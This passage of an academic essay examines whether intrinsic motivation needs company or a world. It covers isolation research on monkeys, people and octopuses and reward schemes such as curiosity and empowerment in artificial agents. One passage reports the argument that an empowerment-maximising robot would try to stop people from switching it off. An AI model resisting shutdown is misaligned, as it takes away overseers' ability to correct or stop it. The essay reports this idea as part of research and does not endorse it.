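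Colombo and colleagues point out that a disconnected hemisphere, unlike an organoid, developed as part of a brain in contact with a body and a world. An unconnected organoid has therefore been environmentally isolated from the start, though not historically isolated, because evolution shaped the genes that guide its growth. If such an organoid could want something, that would be strong evidence against the view that wanting requires a life of sensing and acting.

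It would be very hard to find out whether an isolated mind wants anything. One proposed test for consciousness is to stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen question whether such measures can show that isolated tissue is aware. Researchers validated the measures in people and animals by comparing the results with more familiar signs of consciousness. An organoid offers none of those signs, so a complex response might show only that the tissue is complex.

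Evidence of consciousness would also not settle whether the organoid wanted anything. Scientists can test what an animal wants by offering it two things and seeing which it goes back to. They could attach electrodes to an organoid and see whether it learned to produce one signal more often than another, but the organoid would then be sensing and acting on something outside itself.

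## What does isolation do to motivation in people and animals?

A monkey's wants are easier to study than an organoid's, because a monkey can walk away from things that don't interest it. Studies of isolated monkeys, students, prisoners and orphans mostly concern social isolation, meaning little or no company. Some of the subjects also had less to see and do, but they all had something, and they all had an evolutionary past.

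### Puzzles without prizes

In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave four rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle for twelve days. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged flap. There was nothing inside, but the monkeys kept opening it and became quick at it. Four other monkeys, which had been given the puzzle already undone, did much worse when they later tried it assembled. When the researchers then hid food in the puzzle, the practised monkeys made more mistakes.

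A few years later, in the same laboratory, Robert Butler shut monkeys in a box and found that they would learn which of two coloured cards marked an unlocked window just to look out for a few seconds. They opened the window most often to see another monkey, and more often to see a toy train than to see food.

This was hard to explain with drive theories such as Clark Hull's, which according to *Competence Motivation* dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s. In 1959 Robert White proposed that animals and people also have an urge to affect their surroundings, which he called effectance motivation. A baby who keeps banging a spoon, for example, isn't satisfying a bodily need such as hunger. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find the same idea in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause".

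White's motive requires something to act on, but no companion. The puzzle monkeys fit this, since a pin and a hook were enough to keep them busy. However, laboratories at that time mostly bought monkeys caught in the wild, so these animals had presumably grown up with other monkeys.

### A few hours or days alone

At McGill University in Montreal, William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott (1954) left people with much less to do. They paid 22 male students to lie on a bed in a small room for as long as they could stand it, with breaks for meals and the toilet. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, the students earned $20 a day and lay in a soundproofed cubicle, wearing goggles that let through only a foggy glow and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. They were therefore isolated from other people and partly isolated from their surroundings.

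The students slept at first, then grew restless. They sang, whistled, talked to themselves and tapped their cardboard cuffs together. Most quit within two or three days, although the pay was more than twice what they could usually earn. Donald Hebb, whose department ran the research, reported that one student kept asking for a recording of an old stock-market report. Isolation had made him want almost anything that would hold his attention.

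The students also reported hallucinations and muddled thinking, but their expectations may have caused some of this. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. Those who had signed an alarming consent form and been shown a panic button had more of the symptoms attributed to deprivation than those who knew they were a comparison group. Expectation is less likely to explain the stock-market report.

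Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) found that people could find it difficult to spend even fifteen minutes alone with their thoughts. In their best-known experiment, participants sat alone for that long with a button that gave them an electric shock. All had felt the shock beforehand, and the analysis covered the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

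Kieran Fox and colleagues argued in the same year that the participants' own ratings didn't support newspaper reports that people would rather hurt themselves than think. On average, participants rated their enjoyment near the middle of the scale. Some may have been curious about the shock, and there was nothing else in the room to try. Aya Hatano and colleagues (2022) later found that people who had to sit and wait without distractions enjoyed it more than they had predicted. If curiosity explains many of the shocks, the experiment is evidence that a person left alone still has intrinsic motivation.

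Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020) had forty adults spend ten hours alone in a room without phones or social media and, on another day, go ten hours without food. After the isolation, participants craved company, and a dopamine-rich area of the midbrain responded more strongly to pictures of people socialising. After the fast, the same area responded more strongly to pictures of food. The response to the social pictures was weaker in people who had been lonely for a long time.

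In a 2025 experiment, Tomova and colleagues isolated 40 people aged 16 to 19 for a few hours and found that they became more responsive to rewards in general. The same year, Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported that certain neurons in the hypothalamus of mice become active when a mouse is alone and drive it to seek out others. Isolation on this scale evidently increases some kinds of motivation. The experiments provide less evidence about intrinsic motivation, since they measured cravings and responses to rewards, not whether people still enjoyed an activity for its own sake.

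### Adult monkeys in single cages

Longer isolation has less consistent effects on adult monkeys. Hennessy, McCowan and colleagues (2014), in *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys during routine animal husbandry*, observed 26 males that had just moved from outdoor groups to individual indoor cages. In the first week, 18 sat in a hunched posture and 21 showed at least one of three signs that looked like depression.

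But these monkeys had lost the outdoors as well as their companions. A study described in *Recognising depression in non-human primates* (2025) controlled for this by moving 12 macaques indoors alone and 12 with a partner they got on with. During the first eight days, the lone and paired monkeys did not differ significantly in hunching or activity. After two weeks back in their old groups, they were moved again in the same way, and this time the lone ones hunched more and were less active. None of them met the review's criteria for depression, partly because the signs lasted less than two weeks.

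Living alone can also make a monkey bolder. *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys' affective responding in classic threat processing* (2022) reports that individually housed adults took food from beside threatening objects faster and more often than those housed with others. This might reflect a stronger desire for the food or a weaker response to danger, and we can't tell which from the speed alone.

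### Solitary confinement

The people who spend longest alone are mostly prisoners. Solitary Watch (2023), a group that campaigns against solitary confinement, reports that American prisons and jails hold 122,000 or more people in it on any given day. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Make a Case against Solitary Confinement* reports that most prisoners sentenced to it stay for one to three months, but nearly a quarter stay for over a year.

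In *Psychiatric Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2006), Grassian argues that spending nearly the whole day alone in a cell, with very little stimulation or contact, can cause severe psychiatric harm. He drew on interviews with 14 Massachusetts prisoners who were involved in a lawsuit over their conditions. Craig Haney reaches a similar conclusion in *The Social Psychology of Isolation* (2009). He had earlier interviewed 100 randomly chosen men at Pelican Bay, a California prison, and reported that many became apathetic and some could hardly start doing anything by themselves.

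A study in Colorado found much less harm. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues (2010) gave questionnaires to 247 male prisoners over a year. Those in solitary did not get worse compared with the others, and on average their symptoms improved slightly. Grassian and Haney objected that many of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation, and that prisoners may not confide in researchers who could affect how the prison treats them. Robert Morgan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the quantitative studies and estimated that the harm was small to moderate, and similar to that of imprisonment in general.

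The critics are right about the comparison group, because mixing isolated men into it would make the two groups look more alike than they should. But interviews with men who are suing a prison are a poor guide to how common the harm is. The dispute is mostly about anxiety, depression and psychosis, and only Haney's observations of apathy bear closely on motivation. He attributed the apathy largely to the prison's control over when the men ate, washed, exercised and turned out the light, which hermits can decide for themselves. If he is right, the apathy might come as much from a loss of autonomy, one of the needs in self-determination theory, as from a loss of company.

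### Monkeys raised alone

All these subjects had company before they were isolated. Harlow took monkeys from their mothers at birth to find out what happens without that earlier company. In the experiments reported in *Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958), the infants lived with two dummies, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. They clung to the cloth one even when only the wire one gave milk. *Harlow’s Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that in an unfamiliar room, they explored if the cloth dummy was there and froze if it wasn't.

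In the harshest experiments, Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow (1965, *Total social isolation in monkeys*) kept infant monkeys in a lit steel chamber for the first three, six or twelve months of life, where they could not see or touch any other animal or person. After three months, most of the monkeys adjusted to company within weeks, but one of six refused to eat after release and died five days later. After a year, the monkeys hardly played and mostly cowered when others approached.

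The monkey that starved itself had been eating in the isolation chamber and stopped only when it came out among unfamiliar animals, so isolation had not simply removed its hunger. Some odd behaviour, such as rocking, does begin during isolation, sometimes in the first month, according to Zhang's (2017) review, *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*. The review also reports that isolated monkeys manage simple learning tasks but have trouble with some complicated ones. They explore less than other monkeys, but as adults they eat and drink too much, so their motives are disturbed and some are too strong.

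William Mason, in *Environmental Influences* (1968), thought that fear explained much of isolation's effect on motivation. Chimpanzees raised in isolation avoided a small block of wood or a scrap of cloth, and sometimes needed several weeks of daily exposure before they touched it. An animal with no curiosity would have no reason to touch the block even then, so one plausible reading is that the chimpanzees were still curious but, for a long time, more afraid.

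The steel chamber also combines two kinds of deprivation, because an infant in it has no companions and hardly anything to look at. Mason noted that monkeys raised in duller surroundings were more likely to panic at anything new. Some of the damage may therefore come from a lack of variety rather than a lack of company.

He and Gershon Berkson compared infant monkeys raised with a stationary cloth dummy with others raised with an identical dummy that moved around the cage at irregular times. All three monkeys with the stationary dummy developed persistent rocking, and none of the three with the moving dummy did. If three of the six would have rocked with either dummy, the chance that all three would be in the stationary group was 1 in 20. The monkeys with moving dummies were also less fearful, moved about more and were quicker to approach people.

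The moving dummy sometimes slid away without warning or bumped an infant from behind, and the infants chased it, pounced on it and wrestled with it. Mason called this a "genuine, albeit limited" form of social interaction. De Jaegher and Di Paolo wouldn't, because the dummy isn't an autonomous agent. But it gave the infants some of what a mother would, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that another agent must be part of an infant's motivation. An enactivist could answer that infant monkeys evolved to treat anything soft and lively as a companion, and that the dummy worked by imitating one. That is probably true, but it still makes company a cause of motivation that researchers can partly replace with something else.

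Very little contact may be enough for play to develop. Mason raised infant rhesus monkeys in separate wire cages and let them touch another monkey only during a three-minute test once a day. Over 60 days of testing, or about three hours of contact in total, the infants gradually clung to each other less and played more. After 120 days without contact, they went back to clinging, but they were playing again within days.

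The damage isn't always lasting. Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, found that monkeys isolated for six months made little progress among normal monkeys of the same age, but recovered almost completely with normal three-month-olds, which clung to them instead of attacking them. Melinda Novak and Harlow reported in 1975 that monkeys isolated for a whole year could improve a great deal in the same way. Isolation evidently hadn't destroyed their capacity to play, since about three months with a younger companion could hardly have created it from nothing. Age at isolation matters too, as a Columbia University lecture summary of the Harlows' work says that isolating monkeys after they were 18 months old did not have the same consequences.

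Zhang thinks ethical rules would most likely forbid the harshest of these experiments today. The evidence on total isolation therefore comes mainly from small groups of one or two species, studied half a century ago.

### Children in institutions

No researcher could isolate children like this, but some institutions have come close. In the 1940s René Spitz compared babies in an orphanage, where a few nurses looked after many infants, with babies whose mothers cared for them in a prison nursery. According to McGill University's *History Module*, the orphanage babies were less curious and less playful, and caught more infections. In their second and third years, only two of 26 could walk and say a few words, while the prison children were developing much like children in ordinary families. Poor health and whatever had brought the orphans to the orphanage could each explain part of this difference.

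The Bucharest Early Intervention Project largely avoids the second problem because the researchers chose at random which children would move to foster families. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and colleagues began the project in Romania in the early 2000s with 136 institutionalized children aged about six months to two and a half years. They placed half in foster families and left the other half in the usual care, which at first mostly meant an institution. They also followed a group of children who had always lived with their own families.

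At two and a half and three and a half, the children in the foster group paid more attention and showed more pleasure during simple activities such as a puppet show. At around twelve, according to Margaret Sheridan and colleagues (2018), children from the institutions responded less to rewards than children who had never lived in one, and a foster placement reduced the difference. In a small study, Mitul Mehta and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of adolescents whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions. An area that usually becomes active when people expect to win money responded less in the adoptees than in other teenagers.

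This is the best evidence that early deprivation weakens human motivation, and the random assignment makes a causal explanation much more convincing. But the children in the institutions were not alone, since they shared rooms with many others. They lacked steady adult attention, conversation, toys and variety. The foster families supplied all of these at once, so we can't tell from the project how much each contributed. Working for a reward in a game is also extrinsic motivation in the psychologists' sense, while the pleasure in the puppet show is closer to doing something for its own sake.

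### The octopus and the pill bottle

Humans and rhesus monkeys evolved to grow up among others, so it isn't surprising that they do badly alone. Their doing badly doesn't show that motivation in general requires company. Animals that normally grow up alone are more informative on that question.

An octopus mother guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch. Her young get no care or teaching, and in most species they live largely alone. Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson (1999) gave eight giant Pacific octopuses a floating plastic pill bottle in ten separate trials. The octopuses first examined the bottle with their arms, and most gradually lost interest. But two began to blow it across the tank with jets of water. The current brought it back and they blew it away again, many times in a row.

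Michael Kuba and three colleagues (2006) gave 14 common octopuses objects such as Lego blocks. Nine pushed, pulled or towed the objects in ways the researchers classed as play. Hungry octopuses did this about as much as well-fed ones, which counts against the idea that they were only looking for food.

Play is hard to identify in an animal so unlike us. Biologists usually count behaviour as play only if it serves no immediate purpose and the animal starts it spontaneously, repeats it, and isn't ill or stressed. The bottle game meets these conditions fairly well, but only two of the eight octopuses played it, and a bored animal in a bare tank may do things it would never do in the sea. Even if this wasn't play, the octopuses explored something that they couldn't eat and that offered no reward, much as Harlow's monkeys explored their puzzle.

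Researchers caught these octopuses in the wild, where they may have mated with, fought or avoided others, so they are not a perfect example of lifelong social isolation. Some octopuses off the coast of Australia live close together and throw silt and shells at one another, so "solitary" is a matter of degree. Australian brush-turkey chicks are another useful case. They hatch deep in a mound of rotting leaves, then have to dig themselves out and find food without help from their parents, before they have had any companion to learn from.

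Rhesus monkeys seem to need company, or a decent imitation of it, to develop normal curiosity, whereas octopuses don't. The simplest explanation is that company helps to produce curiosity in some species but isn't part of curiosity itself. Someone who thinks company is part of motivation itself could reply that octopuses and brush-turkeys have only a simpler kind of motivation. This may be right about social motives, such as wanting to win an argument or please a relative, but it is harder to defend for curiosity, because a monkey with a latch and an octopus with a bottle behave so similarly.

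The octopuses provide no similar evidence about environmental isolation. The two that played had no companions in the tank, but they could squirt water at a bottle, and a current brought it back. In the sea, octopuses also have to catch crabs and hide from eels, and their ancestors faced the same pressures for millions of years.

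## Does a machine that generates its own rewards have intrinsic motivation?

Unlike a biologist wondering what an octopus finds rewarding about a pill bottle, a programmer can look up what her learning program is rewarded for, because she wrote the rule that computes the reward. She can also run the program alone in a simulated world from its first moment and observe what it does. Many programs compute rewards from their own learning or control, so they have intrinsic motivation in the engineers' sense. It is harder to say whether they have it in the psychologists' or enactivists' sense.

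### Curiosity and television static

In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program in which one part predicts what the program will sense next, another chooses its actions, and the reward is the size of the prediction error. The program therefore goes wherever it can't yet predict what will happen. But it can never learn to predict some things, such as the flicker of an untuned television, so it would keep getting rewarded for watching them. Schmidhuber soon changed the reward to the improvement in the program's predictions, now usually called learning progress. Salge and colleagues describe the best world for such an agent as one with surprises that the agent can learn to expect.

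Suppose an agent lives in a room with a panel of switches and a television showing static. Each time it practises with the switches, its prediction error for them halves. Its average prediction error for the static never changes.

| Visit | Error, switches | Progress, switches | Error, static | Progress, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 8 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
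| 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching something like television static, which it can't learn to predict. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned to reach the goal of the maze much more slowly, although some eventually got there.

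An agent rewarded for progress ignores the static and practises with the switches. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tried this reward on a robot dog, which they put on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit. The robot moved to another activity when it stopped learning from the current one, in an order nobody had programmed.

In a small closed room this reward runs out. By the tenth visit the agent gains less than 0.02 from the switches and still nothing from the static, so it has almost no reason to do one thing rather than another. The student at McGill was in a similar position, but he could ask for an old stock-market report, and he kept doing so.

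The size of the world matters more here than whether it is closed. A program that proved theorems could keep improving for a very long time without outside contact, because it can check its own proofs. Isolation therefore doesn't always exhaust this kind of curiosity, though it does when there is little to learn.

### Counting options on a grid

Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to affect what it senses, whether or not it has anything left to learn. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as a measure of the options that are both available and visible to an organism. For a single step, the formula is:

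E = max I(S′; A)

A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I(S′; A) is the mutual information between them, which measures how much the next sensor reading reveals, on average, about which action the agent took. "Max" means the largest value this can take across all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The agent doesn't have to choose its actions in the way that gives this value, because empowerment measures what it could do. If actions have no random effects, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

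In a simple example, an agent on a grid can sense which square it is on, and can stay there or move one square up, down, left or right. Far from any wall, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes the usual convention, under which such a move leaves the agent where it was. Three of its five actions then have the same result, and it can reach only three squares.

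The corner also shows why the formula needs a maximum. If the agent picked its five actions equally often, it would stay put 60 per cent of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. If it picked them so that it landed on each of the three squares a third of the time, the mutual information would reach its maximum of log2 3, or 1.58 bits.

| Position | Results of one step | Empowerment | Results of two steps | Empowerment |
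|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Sealed cell | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment will move from the corner to the open floor, where it has more options. It may then stay there and do nothing, because it is rewarded for having options even if it never uses them. Neither this agent nor a curious one, which runs out of reward in an empty room, behaves much like the monkeys that kept opening an empty puzzle.

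In the sealed cell every action scores zero, so the measure gives the agent no reason to push against the walls. A prisoner in the same position would want to get out because he could do nothing there. The agent might push if it looked further ahead and knew that the wall would give way after ten attempts, because its ten-step empowerment would be above zero.

Salge and colleagues point out that an agent on an endless grid has zero empowerment if it has no idea where it is, just as it would if it were walled in, because it can't predict where moving up will take it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, gives a less extreme case with a box in the middle of a grid. Every square has the same empowerment unless the agent can sense the box, in which case the squares near the box have more, even though sensing it gives the agent no more power over the world.

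This agent would avoid randomness, whereas one that seeks prediction error would be drawn to it. A gale that blew the agent about regardless of what it did would lower its empowerment, so it would keep away. It also doesn't need company. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies the measure to groups and lets a designer choose which part of the future an agent tries to control. If the designer chose another agent's position, the first agent would try to influence that companion and would lose empowerment if it left. The first agent would then have a social motive of sorts, but only because of the designer's choice.

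### Why not stay in a dark room?

Some researchers build agents that avoid surprises instead of seeking them. They draw on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that, roughly, living things persist by staying in the states that are normal for them, as a fish stays in water, and so avoid sensing anything improbable. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than the improbability of what the organism senses, and is easier to calculate. In active inference, the associated theory of action, an agent chooses its actions to keep free energy low.

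An agent that sought only to reduce surprise would seem to be best off in a dark, silent room, where it could predict everything. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith infers that reducing surprise can't be the whole point of perceiving and acting. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes this argument and rejects it.

The standard reply is that something is surprising only relative to what an agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that agents have innate or learned expectations, such as having enough sugar and water, and that most of them would find a dark room very surprising. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.95 to being well fed and 0.01 to starving. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.07 bits for being well fed and 6.64 bits for starving. After a day or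 two in the dark, leaving is less surprising than staying. Recent versions of the theory also count the information an agent can expect to gain, which gives it a reason to explore. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well stay in the room, since bats expect to spend long periods in the dark.

The reply explains why a hungry animal would leave, but it does so by treating the animal's needs as expectations, which now take the place of goals. That leaves the question of where the expectations came from. A bat gets them from evolution and experience, while a program usually gets them from the person who typed in the probabilities. An agent whose model had been built around an empty room would never want to leave it.

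The mathematics of active inference doesn't require this motive either. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) shows that one can replace the theory's measure of what is worth doing with another, such as empowerment, and keep the rest of the framework, so someone still has to decide what the agent will pursue.

### Two principles for building an agent

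Enactivists think that no choice of formula would be enough. Froese and Ziemke started from Jonas's view that an organism must keep acting to exist, whereas a robot can sit on a shelf for a year. In their 2009 paper they proposed two design principles, which Guckelsberger and Salge quote:

1. **Constitutive autonomy:** the system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description.
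2. **Adaptivity:** it must be able to regulate its dealings with its surroundings in relation to a limit on what it can survive.

The first principle requires the engineer to set up conditions in which an agent forms and keeps itself going, rather than assemble the agent herself. The second principle depends on the first, because a limit she wrote into the program would be hers rather than the agent's.

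Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment could do much to meet both principles. If an agent can no longer affect anything it senses, it can't get energy or repair itself, so they treat zero empowerment as the boundary of its existence. A robot with a full battery still reaches this boundary if somebody switches it off. A robot that maintained its empowerment would therefore try to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody had told it to protect itself. They also describe an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind. The agent is as intact at the edge as in the middle, but it can treat the edge as worse because the wind is more likely to blow it off from there and leave it unable to act.

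Empowerment is an attractive answer to the complaint that designers supply values from outside, since its formula doesn't mention specific things such as batteries or bridges. Because maintaining empowerment means preserving the ability to maintain it, Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that a system which does this has organisational closure. That doesn't follow, because a number that helps to keep itself above zero isn't a network of processes that produce one another. When the empowerment of the agent in the sealed cell drops to zero bits, the program that simulates the agent keeps running as before.

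Zero empowerment is also an odd place to draw the line between existing and not existing. The patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome who remembered being completely paralysed had almost no influence over what they sensed. Guckelsberger and Salge could reply that these patients would have died without help, since their definition concerns whether an agent can recover by itself. But the patients still wanted things, so losing the ability to recover by oneself can't be the same as losing one's motives.

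Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent precarious, which is the point that matters most to an enactivist. The precariousness has to come from something else, though maximising empowerment can help a precarious agent avoid falling apart. In a simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, for example, agents that maximised empowerment survived when energy was scarce.

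### Robots with something to lose

Some engineers have tried to supply it. In the late 1940s Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called "tortoises", which returned to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Modern versions derive a reward from the body's needs. In a scheme that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, an agent has a target for each bodily variable, and its reward is how much closer an action brings the variable to that target. If the target is 10 units of energy, a robot that charges from 4 to 7 gets a reward of 3, and one that charges from 10 to 13 gets a reward of −3. The scheme therefore ranks 8 units above 5, which the bare definition of adaptivity doesn't do.

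Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 that engineers build robots out of soft materials full of sensors. Most robots are hard to damage, so they have little to protect. A soft robot could be damaged in many small ways and would have a body to look after.

Rafiee and Sutton accept that a controller with a target tracks how well it is doing, but they object that someone else set the target. A battery also doesn't make a robot precarious in the way a cell is, because if the battery runs out on Monday and somebody recharges it on Friday, the robot carries on where it stopped.

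Bacterial spores can lie dormant for years, so being able to stop can't be the whole difference between machines and living things. The better contrast is in what their activity does to their own parts. A bacterium that wakes up has to start rebuilding itself at once, and its activity makes the parts that are active, whereas a robot's driving around only wears out its motors. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance should mean for a machine, and offer battery level, intact hardware and learned skills as candidates.

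The last of these is close to Di Paolo's suggestion that engineers give robots mechanisms for acquiring habits, which doesn't require robots to build themselves. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) take this up in *The Problem of Meaning*. If a habit fades unless the robot keeps performing it, the habit is precarious even if the robot's body isn't. Situations could then be good or bad for the robot depending on whether they let the habit continue.

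They propose active inference as the mathematics for such a robot. One can describe almost anything as minimising free energy, including two synchronised pendulums, so Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish systems that merely fit the description from those that compare possible courses of action by how much free energy each is likely to lead to. Their example of the second kind is a simulated bacterium that learned when to swim straight and when to tumble by weighing the food it expected to find against the information it expected to gain.

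Di Paolo and other enactivists reject the combination. Their objection, as Kiverstein and colleagues report it, is that an organism's adaptive acts can change the rules governing its later behavior, whereas the mathematics describes a system that keeps returning to the same range of states and retains no trace of how it got there. Learning to drive, for example, changes what a person can do and want, rather than just moving her among states already available to her. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that a system that balances exploring against exploiting what it knows will never settle for long, and so can retain the effects of its history. They admit that nobody has yet built the formal models that would show this.

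Even with a complete model, the simulated bacterium would be in the same position as the spreadsheet that tracked a store of energy, because the modellers decided that it should prefer food and nothing happens to it if it finds none. Kiverstein and colleagues claim only that it has a minimal form of agency in its movements, without the self-production of a living cell. Rafiee and Sutton's verdict on full autonomy still seems right.

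### Didn't evolution choose our rewards?

An engineer can reply that people's motives also have an outside origin. She chose what her machine finds rewarding, while evolution shaped what people find rewarding. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also draws this contrast. We still consider a child's curiosity the child's own, so by this argument an outside origin shouldn't disqualify the machine's motives either.

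Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned the comparison into an experiment in 2009. They defined a simulated agent's fitness, then searched through many possible rewards for the one that made agents fittest. In one simulation, an agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its fitness depended only on eating. Agents that were also rewarded for not being thirsty did better than agents rewarded only for eating. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) summarises the work as showing that the best reward can differ from the measure of fitness. This suggests how evolution could have produced creatures that enjoy things for their own sake.

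It can't matter much whether somebody chose a motive on purpose, as engineers do and evolution doesn't. Shepherds deliberately bred dogs that love to herd, and a collie's eagerness to chase sheep is as much its own as a wolf's eagerness to hunt. So the engineer's reply succeeds against anyone who argues only that the machine got its reward from someone else.

Enactivists have a different argument, which doesn't depend on who chose what the agent seeks. If a programmer changes one plus sign to a minus, so that her agent seeks the squares with the lowest empowerment, the agent moves to a corner and stays there, and the program runs as well as before. But if a mutation makes a bacterium swim away from sugar, it starves. The bacterium's preference can therefore be wrong by a standard that comes from its own makeup, whereas the only standard for the agent's preference is the programmer's.

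This argument gives sensible results even when a system's origin and its organisation suggest different answers about whose goals it has. If a chemist built a working cell from scratch, its goals would be its own, even though she had designed every part. Evolving a program's reward in a simulation, instead of writing it by hand, would not change whose goal it was.

The engineer could try adding a rule that deletes the program if its score falls too low, which would make a reversed sign fatal. But she could also remove that rule and the program would keep running, whereas nobody can remove a cell's need to rebuild itself and leave the cell otherwise unchanged.

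The argument proves less than the enactivist needs, because many human motives fail the same test. If the castaway came to hate carving, he would fish more and probably live longer. The enactivist can answer that carving is a self-sustaining habit with its own standards. But if habits are enough, then a robot whose habits faded without practice should qualify too, as Kiverstein and colleagues think. She has to either accept that the robot has intrinsic motivation or explain why the castaway's love of carving is his own in a way that the robot's habits are not. Pointing out that he is alive helps only if she can show how his metabolism makes the carving matter to him.

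Psychologists ask whether someone finds an activity satisfying, and neither a rising reward value nor a body that might fall apart settles that. A reward signal changes what a program does next, much as dopamine changes what a rat does next on Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire. If he is right, a learning program could already want things, but wanting may require a disposition to feel pleasure, and nobody has shown that a learning program has one.

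### Why add other agents?

Joel Leibo and colleagues raised a more practical problem for solitary learners in 2019. They argued that a lone agent in a fixed world stops developing once it has mastered that world, however good its learning rule is. When several agents share a world, each one's new skill becomes a problem for the others to solve. They called the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum, because nobody has to design it.

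The best-known example came from OpenAI later that year, when Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades, so the hiders locked the ramps in place before hiding. The seekers later learned to ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too. When the researchers instead rewarded agents for exploring, the agents moved the objects around, but in ways that made much less sense to a human observer.

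The hiders acquired a goal that an agent alone in that yard would not have had, since locking a ramp is pointless unless somebody might climb it. But they locked it to avoid being seen, which the researchers had rewarded from the beginning. Their opponents led them to a new way of achieving a goal they already had. This is plainly extrinsic motivation in the psychologists' sense, and it isn't intrinsic in the engineers' sense either, because the reward was built into the game. The series of new strategies also came to an end, so agents with opponents can run out of problems too.

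In 2022, Cédric Colas and colleagues, including Oudeyer, gave other agents a larger role. Following Vygotsky, they argued that agents built to set their own goals should learn how to do so from human language and culture. In an earlier simulation of theirs, a partner described what an agent had just done, for example that it had picked up something red. The agent later recombined these words into goals that nobody had described to it. It needed the partner in order to learn the words, but could go on inventing goals after the partner had gone, as the castaway went on carving without his uncle.

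Work from 2025 onward weakens the claim that a learner needs someone else to supply its problems. Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programming puzzles for itself and solve them, while another program ran the code to check the answers. The model received no reward for setting a puzzle it always or never solved, and the most reward for one it solved only occasionally. This is close to a reward for learning progress. The model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, so it wasn't historically isolated, but it produced new problems without a companion.

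*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests combining intrinsic rewards that fail in different ways, so that one can make up for another's weakness. On the grid, for instance, curiosity might get an agent that seeks empowerment to leave the middle of the floor, and empowerment might keep a curious agent away from the static. The paper also proposes limiting the energy available in artificial environments, so that an agent standing still would at least be using up a limited supply.

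A lone program can also copy itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human Go player by playing only against itself, starting from random moves. If a copy counts as another agent, a machine can end its own social isolation, which a castaway cannot do. Otherwise, the program needed an opponent at its own level, which it could provide without another agent.

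## Do language-model agents left alone have goals of their own?

AlphaGo Zero could pursue only one goal, winning at Go, which its programmers had fixed. A large language model is a program trained to continue text, so it can put almost any goal into words. Engineers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. They give it some text, carry out whatever action its reply calls for, add the result to the text and run the model again. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) contrasts such agents with simpler learners that get a reward for curiosity. That reward scores single actions, whereas a language-model agent can write a whole task for itself and work on it. The starting text usually includes a task from a user, but some researchers have left the task out to see what the agent does without one.

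### Ten cycles without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models as agents, three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's last message in one cycle became its input in the next. The agent could keep notes in a searchable memory and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run any programs it wrote. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

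All 18 agents found something to do. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. The table lists them, along with the average number of messages each model sent to the operator.

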